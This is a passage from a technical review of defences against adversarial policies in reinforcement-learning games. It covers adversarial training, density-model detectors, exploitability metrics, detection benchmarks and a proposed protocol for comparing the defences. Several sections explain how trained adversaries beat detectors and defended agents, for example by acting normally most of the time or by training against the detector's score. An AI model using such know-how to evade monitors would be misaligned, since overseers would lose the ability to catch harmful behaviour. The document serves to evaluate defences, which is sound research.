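A search in October 2026 found no study that measured W(c) for an adversarial policy. The closest work is Liu and colleagues' experiment in RoboSumo. Its result looks more like the unfavourable curve, because limiting the adversary to a fifth of the steps made it less conspicuous without lowering its win rate.

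The experiment limited how far the adversary's policy could depart from normal, but it didn't limit how unlikely the resulting play could be under a density model. An adversary that behaves normally four-fifths of the time could still make a few moves strange enough to set off an alarm. The experiment also set no alarm threshold, so its results can't show whether a detector would have caught the adversary.

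Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the attack can change the distribution of states. If the attacker controls a share ε of the steps, the total difference between the distributions with and without the attack is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 198ε. The total difference between two distributions can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 1%. At ε = 0.2 the bound is 39.6, so it can't explain why the adversary in RoboSumo changed the states so little.

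*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (2025) measured a similar trade-off in games by training a simulated cheater to earn rewards while avoiding detection. As the penalty for being detectable rose, the cheater took less direct routes and earned less, but it could still evade the detector and keep an advantage over many games. Training the detector against the cheater reduced the cheater's earnings at the same level of detectability. But that detector learned from examples of cheating, while a density model learns only from normal play. The cheater was also trying to gain an advantage in the game, not to exploit a weakness in one particular victim.

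## How to test whether either defence generalises

A developer who says a defence works could mean that it stops the attack used to develop it, that it also stops other existing attacks, or that it stops adversaries newly trained against it. Each claim needs a different experiment, though people often fail to distinguish them.

| Experiment | Claim it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Play the defended victim against the adversary used to build the defence | It stops that attack | The fine-tuned runner, which cut the known adversary's win rate to around 10% |
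| Bring in adversaries trained against other victims or by other methods | It stops other existing attacks | Guo and colleagues' victims, retrained on one attack and tested on another |
| Freeze the defended victim and train new adversaries against it | It stops new adversaries, up to the methods and compute the attacker used | The second attack on the fine-tuned runner, which succeeded |

Czempin and Gleave point out that Vinitsky and colleagues tested their robot controllers against adversaries taken from other training runs, which is the second experiment, not the third. Such an adversary learned to beat a different victim, so it may fail only because its attack depends on how that victim behaves.

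The second experiment is still needed even if the third is run. In Go, three victims withstood the adversaries trained against them, whose training had stalled, but lost to an adversary trained later against a different victim.

The claims apply to detectors too. A density model is fitted only to normal play, but the developer may have looked at known attacks when choosing which layer to model or where to set the threshold. If so, detecting those attacks supports only the first claim.

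### Measuring a trained defence

A test of adversarial training should report at least three numbers: the win rate of newly trained adversaries, the compute used to train them as a share of the victim's training compute, and the victim's win rate against normal opponents. Without the victim's win rate against normal opponents, the runner trained only against the adversary would look like a success despite doing poorly against those opponents.

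The compute figure matters because very different players can have the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to one clever line of play. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable, but finding the strong program's weakness takes far more training.

Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness that make these measurements more precise.

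A system is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never take over some of its decisions and consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, because otherwise the person would have to predict the system's mistakes. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, some Go beginners capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can happen to spoil an attack.

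None of the defended Go programs meets the standard of human robustness, because each loses games in which an amateur would capture the group inside the ring. A single such loss disproves human robustness, which no number of games can prove. The definition is harder to apply to the robot games, since nobody can steer a humanoid joint by joint.

**Training-compute robustness** is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the victim in a chosen share of games, using no more compute per move than the victim. For a 50% win rate, it can't exceed the compute used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against the original. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights needs no training compute to reach 50%, so the measure is only useful for attackers who can't.

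Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments give only an upper limit on the compute needed to beat a defended program. The original KataGo network won 66% of games against the Go program that went through nine rounds of adversarial training, which was playing at 4,096 visits. The original network was trained with 77% as much compute as that program, so the limit was 77% before anyone had attacked the finished program. The ninth adversary lowered it to 26%. Failed attacks don't raise this limit, and a better attack could lower it further.

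**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim uses more compute on each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the same program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it improves much more slowly against the adversary, extra search isn't correcting the mistake the adversary exploits. All the defended Go programs had this problem with the strongest adversaries, though not with the gift attack. The measure doesn't apply to the runner, which doesn't search.

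### When a failed attack shows only a weak attacker

Because nobody can compute the exact best response in a large game, Timbers and colleagues replace it with a trained attacker that combines search with a neural network, and call the result approximate exploitability. Suppose the attacker earns g₁ on average when it plays first against the agent, and g₂ when it plays second. The approximate exploitability is:

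(g₁ + g₂) / 2

The formula omits the value of equilibrium play because the two players' equilibrium values cancel out in a zero-sum game. The result is a lower bound, as with any trained attacker.

The method works well in small games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly for comparison. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the neural-network version found 86% to 97% of the true exploitability. The researchers then tested it on three very simple players in two-player Texas hold'em, alongside local best response, an older method that searches only a short way ahead and uses a poker-specific rule of thumb.

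| Victim | Share of true exploitability found by the trained attacker | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Acts at random | 99% | 65% |

The trained attacker missed nearly a third of what it could have won from a player that always calls. Local best response did well against that player because its rule of thumb assumes the opponent always calls, but it did badly against the random player. A defence tested with only one of these methods could look much safer than it is.

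Repeating a failed attack may not help. Timbers and colleagues reran the attack that had failed on their chess program and got similar results. They suggest starting from a network trained to predict the outcomes of the victim's games against itself, instead of random weights.

Testing a defence against a strong normal opponent does not replace testing it against an attacker, because a strong player can fail to exploit serious weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a player very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what it could have won from a badly flawed opponent.

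A tester should first run the attack on a victim with a known weakness. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure against the defended victim is little evidence that the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) offers a model for the next step. Its researchers searched each published defence's paper and source code for reasons the defence might still fail, then built an attack around those reasons.

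### What a thousand games can show

Suppose a defended victim plays 1,000 games against an adversary and loses none. The true loss rate q could still be above zero. To find the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the tester looks for the q at which a run of n games without a loss would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.025, so q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If a defended agent loses none of its 1,000 test games, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its loss rate is about 0.37%. With 50 games the limit is 7.1%, so an agent with no losses in 50 games could still lose many over a longer run. Tseng and colleagues use the same type of interval for their win rates.

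The 0.37% figure applies only to that adversary, and playing it another million times would only narrow the interval for that adversary. To estimate how often new adversaries would succeed, the tester has to count training runs instead of games. If three independently trained adversaries all fail, the same formula with n = 3 gives an upper limit of 71% on the share of such runs that could still succeed. After 20 failures the limit is 17%, though it still applies only to runs of the same attack method.

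The attacker also needs only one success. If each training run has a 10% chance of finding a winning strategy, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and the defence will look sound. But an attacker who makes 20 runs will succeed at least once 88% of the time. Testers should therefore report the best adversary as well as the average. They should pick it using one set of games and measure its win rate on another, because the highest win rate in the first set is usually partly due to luck.

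### Measuring a detector

The basic measure of a detector is the share of attacked games it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate per game. The tester has to check that rate on normal games that were not used to set the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 such games set off the alarm, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Some of these games should include normal opponents the density model has never seen, since unfamiliar wrestlers looked so abnormal in Sumo Humans.

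The second measure is how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. Delays are only comparable between detectors with the same false-alarm rate, because a detector that goes off constantly will always seem fast.

The most important measure is the win rate of the whole system, including the detector and its response. A detection rate can't show whether a detected adversary still beats the fallback policy.

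### Benchmarks without adversaries

Many detector papers instead report AUROC, another name for the AUC given earlier for Prashant and colleagues' detector. Three reinforcement learning benchmarks show what AUROC leaves out.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered the physics of two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in Pong. They kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed, which is sensible because it ties unusual conditions to harm. They compared three detectors based on how uncertain the agent's network was.

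The best scores from repeated trials were 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.73 for swinging up a pendulum and 0.91 for Pong. In the cart task, the top-scoring detector scored 0.993 in one trial but 0.826 to 0.870 in the other four, and a user could not know in advance which kind of trial they had.

#### Anomalies that last

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier benchmarks relied too heavily on anomalies with no pattern over time, unlike a smudge on a camera lens, which produces a run of related errors. In its experiments, agents trained with random noise that was independent from step to step. Partway through each test episode, the noise became correlated over time but stayed equally strong, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that noise was present.

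The DEXTER detector examines the last ten steps. For each value in the observation, it calculates statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between steps. It then applies isolation forests to these statistics. The forests split the data at random, and points that take few splits to separate from the rest are treated as unusual.

A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the evidence over time. If A is the anomaly score at the current step and Ā is the average score in normal play, the running total S becomes:

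S = max(0, previous S + A − Ā)

The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, which Nasvytis and colleagues chose to give false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. This is the right kind of target for a game, but their published algorithm omits S's reset to zero when calculating the threshold. If Ā is 0.5 and the scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, S reaches 0.6 with the reset but only 0.4 without it. If their code matches the published algorithm, the true false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%, and the two measures they report, AUROC and detection time, would not show this.

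DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 new test conditions. PEDM, the leading earlier detector, predicts the next state and measures the error. It did no better than guessing in the simplest test, but it usually beat DEXTER on an older benchmark with severe changes to the agent's actions or the physics. PEDM caught one severe change to the cart task's actions in about one step, while DEXTER+C took 53. A detector that finds slow, subtle anomalies well may therefore be poor at finding sudden ones.

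#### Good ranking, late alarms

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) is a larger comparison that tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon lander. Some faults altered the recorded observations, while others changed the engines or the physics during flight. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights, and every fault began at step 166 of 500. The table gives averages over the nine faults for four of the detectors.

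| Detector | AUROC | Steps before the alarm (maximum 334) | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of abnormal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.87 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.84 | 49 | 38% |
| Kernel density | 0.73 | 163 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 109 | 74% |

Of the eight detectors, PEDM was the best at ranking abnormal steps above normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in held-out normal flight, and scores during faults often didn't reach it until late in the episode. This delay could make PEDM the worst of the eight for a runner that is about to fall over.

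A quick alarm can be just as misleading. When the lander received old observations instead of current ones, the time-series detector raised an alarm after 73 steps, compared with 323 for PEDM. But its AUROC for that fault was 0.53, so it separated faulty steps from normal ones barely better than chance.

The benchmark also controls for scores that change with time. One detector's scores rose late in every flight, so it scored 0.81 even when Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had begun in a normal flight. They corrected for this by comparing each abnormal step with a normal step at the same point in the episode, which lowered that detector's average from 0.90 to 0.54. A test on adversarial policies needs the same correction, because a game's late positions differ from its early ones regardless of who is playing.

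None of the three benchmarks includes a trained adversary. The only opponent in any of them is the computer-controlled paddle in Pong, which plays as usual while the images change. Nasvytis and colleagues mention adversarial attacks only as a reason to want better detectors. A high score on these benchmarks is evidence that a detector can catch faults and noise, but the benchmarks don't test any of the three claims about adversarial policies.

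### What counts as a different attack

Researchers have tested image classifiers' defences against attacks kept out of training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer didn't know about and that doesn't change the image's correct label. Its test uses six such attacks, including adversarial fog, snow and warping, at six strengths each.

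Attacks differ in difficulty, so one way to score a defence is to divide the defended model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that training on that attack can achieve, and multiply by 100. A score of 100 means the defence works as well as if its designer had known about the attack.

One series of models was trained on attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount. As the size of the training attack grew from 4 to 32, the models' score for resisting that kind of attack rose from 72 to 88, but their average score for resisting the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42 to 32.

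The same calculation works for Guo and colleagues' earlier results against their stronger adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, victims achieved 86% after retraining on the weaker adversary and 93% after retraining on the stronger one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 92. The score is 51 in Kick and Defend and only 4 in StarCraft II. Victims with no retraining would have scored 28, 21 and 2 respectively. Averaging the scores would hide how much they differ between games.

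An average over all attacks can also hide poor results on unseen ones. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a separate average for unseen attacks, and tests of adversarial policies should do the same. They should also report the worst result for any single attack, since a real attacker would choose that attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises against training on the attacks used to test general robustness. Once a developer has used a held-out attack to improve a defence, the next test needs a new held-out attack.

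It is hard to decide which attacks are different in a game. Training the attacker with a new random seed isn't enough, because it may learn the same trick. Using a new training algorithm is better, but the resulting attack can still exploit the same weakness. The test would be circular if two attacks counted as different whenever a defence against one failed against the other, because no defence could then generalise to a different attack.

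It is better to classify attacks by how the victim loses before testing any defence on them. In Go, a tester can ask whether a human would counter two attacks in the same way. By that standard, ring attacks of any size or shape belong to one family, and the gift attack belongs to another. In You Shall Not Pass, the tester can check whether the adversary touches the runner, and whether hiding the adversary from the runner stops the attack. An adversary that makes the runner collapse from a distance would then belong to a different family from one that trips it, even if both lie on the floor.

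### A protocol for comparing the defences

No published study has compared both defences under the same conditions. You Shall Not Pass is a good environment for doing so, because the attack works reliably there and takes little compute to run. The following design gives each defence processor time equivalent to 100 million time steps of training.

1. Train five runners by self-play from different random seeds, and make four copies of each.
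2. Spend the full budget on every copy. The undefended copy continues with self-play, so that extra training alone can't explain a difference. The second copy alternates between new adversaries and retraining against a pool of all earlier ones, plus normal opponents. The third gets a density model of its activations, fitted to games against many normal opponents, and switches to a masked policy after an alarm. The fourth gets both defences, with half the budget for each.
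3. Set each detector to raise a false alarm in 1% of normal games, and check this with normal opponents that neither the density model nor the threshold has used.
4. Freeze all 20 systems and attack each one with three methods: the original attack, Wu and colleagues' attack and Guo and colleagues' attack. Let the defenders use only the first of these during training. Run each method from three starting points: random weights, a known adversary and a normal opponent.
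5. Give each attack up to 100 million time steps, and save copies of the adversary along the way. Train it against the whole system, including the fallback policy, and let it see the detector's score.
6. Play every saved adversary against every system, choose the best one for each system, and measure its win rate over 1,000 new games. Classify the winning attacks by contact and masking.
7. Play each system for 1,000 games against new normal opponents.

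This makes 180 attack runs. Each would take about 40 hours on four processor cores at the speed of the original experiment, so 20 four-core machines could finish in 15 days.

Before the results can support any conclusion, the attacks must beat the undefended runners about as often as the original adversary did, and they must beat the detection system when its alarm is disconnected. If they fail either control, the attacker is too weak for the comparison to be informative.

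With 1,000 games per system, chance alone can produce a difference of about four percentage points, and variation between training runs will add to that. A margin of ten points, fixed in advance and applied to the average over the five runners, is therefore reasonable. The developer also has to state how often adversaries are likely to appear. If they play 5% of games, a defence must prevent 19 points of losses in attacked games for every point of losses it adds in normal games.

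| System | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| No defence | At least one defence reduces total losses at the expected rate of attack |
| Adversarial training | New adversaries win within ten points of their rate against the undefended runners, even if the known adversary now fails |
| Detection | New adversaries win within ten points of their rate with the alarm disconnected |
| Both | New adversaries win at least as often as they do against the better single defence |

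The record of alarms would help explain why the detection defence failed. If the adversary won without setting off the alarm, the density model missed the attack. If it won after an alarm, either the alarm came too late or the adversary had learned to beat the masked runner. The time of the alarm would help distinguish these two cases.
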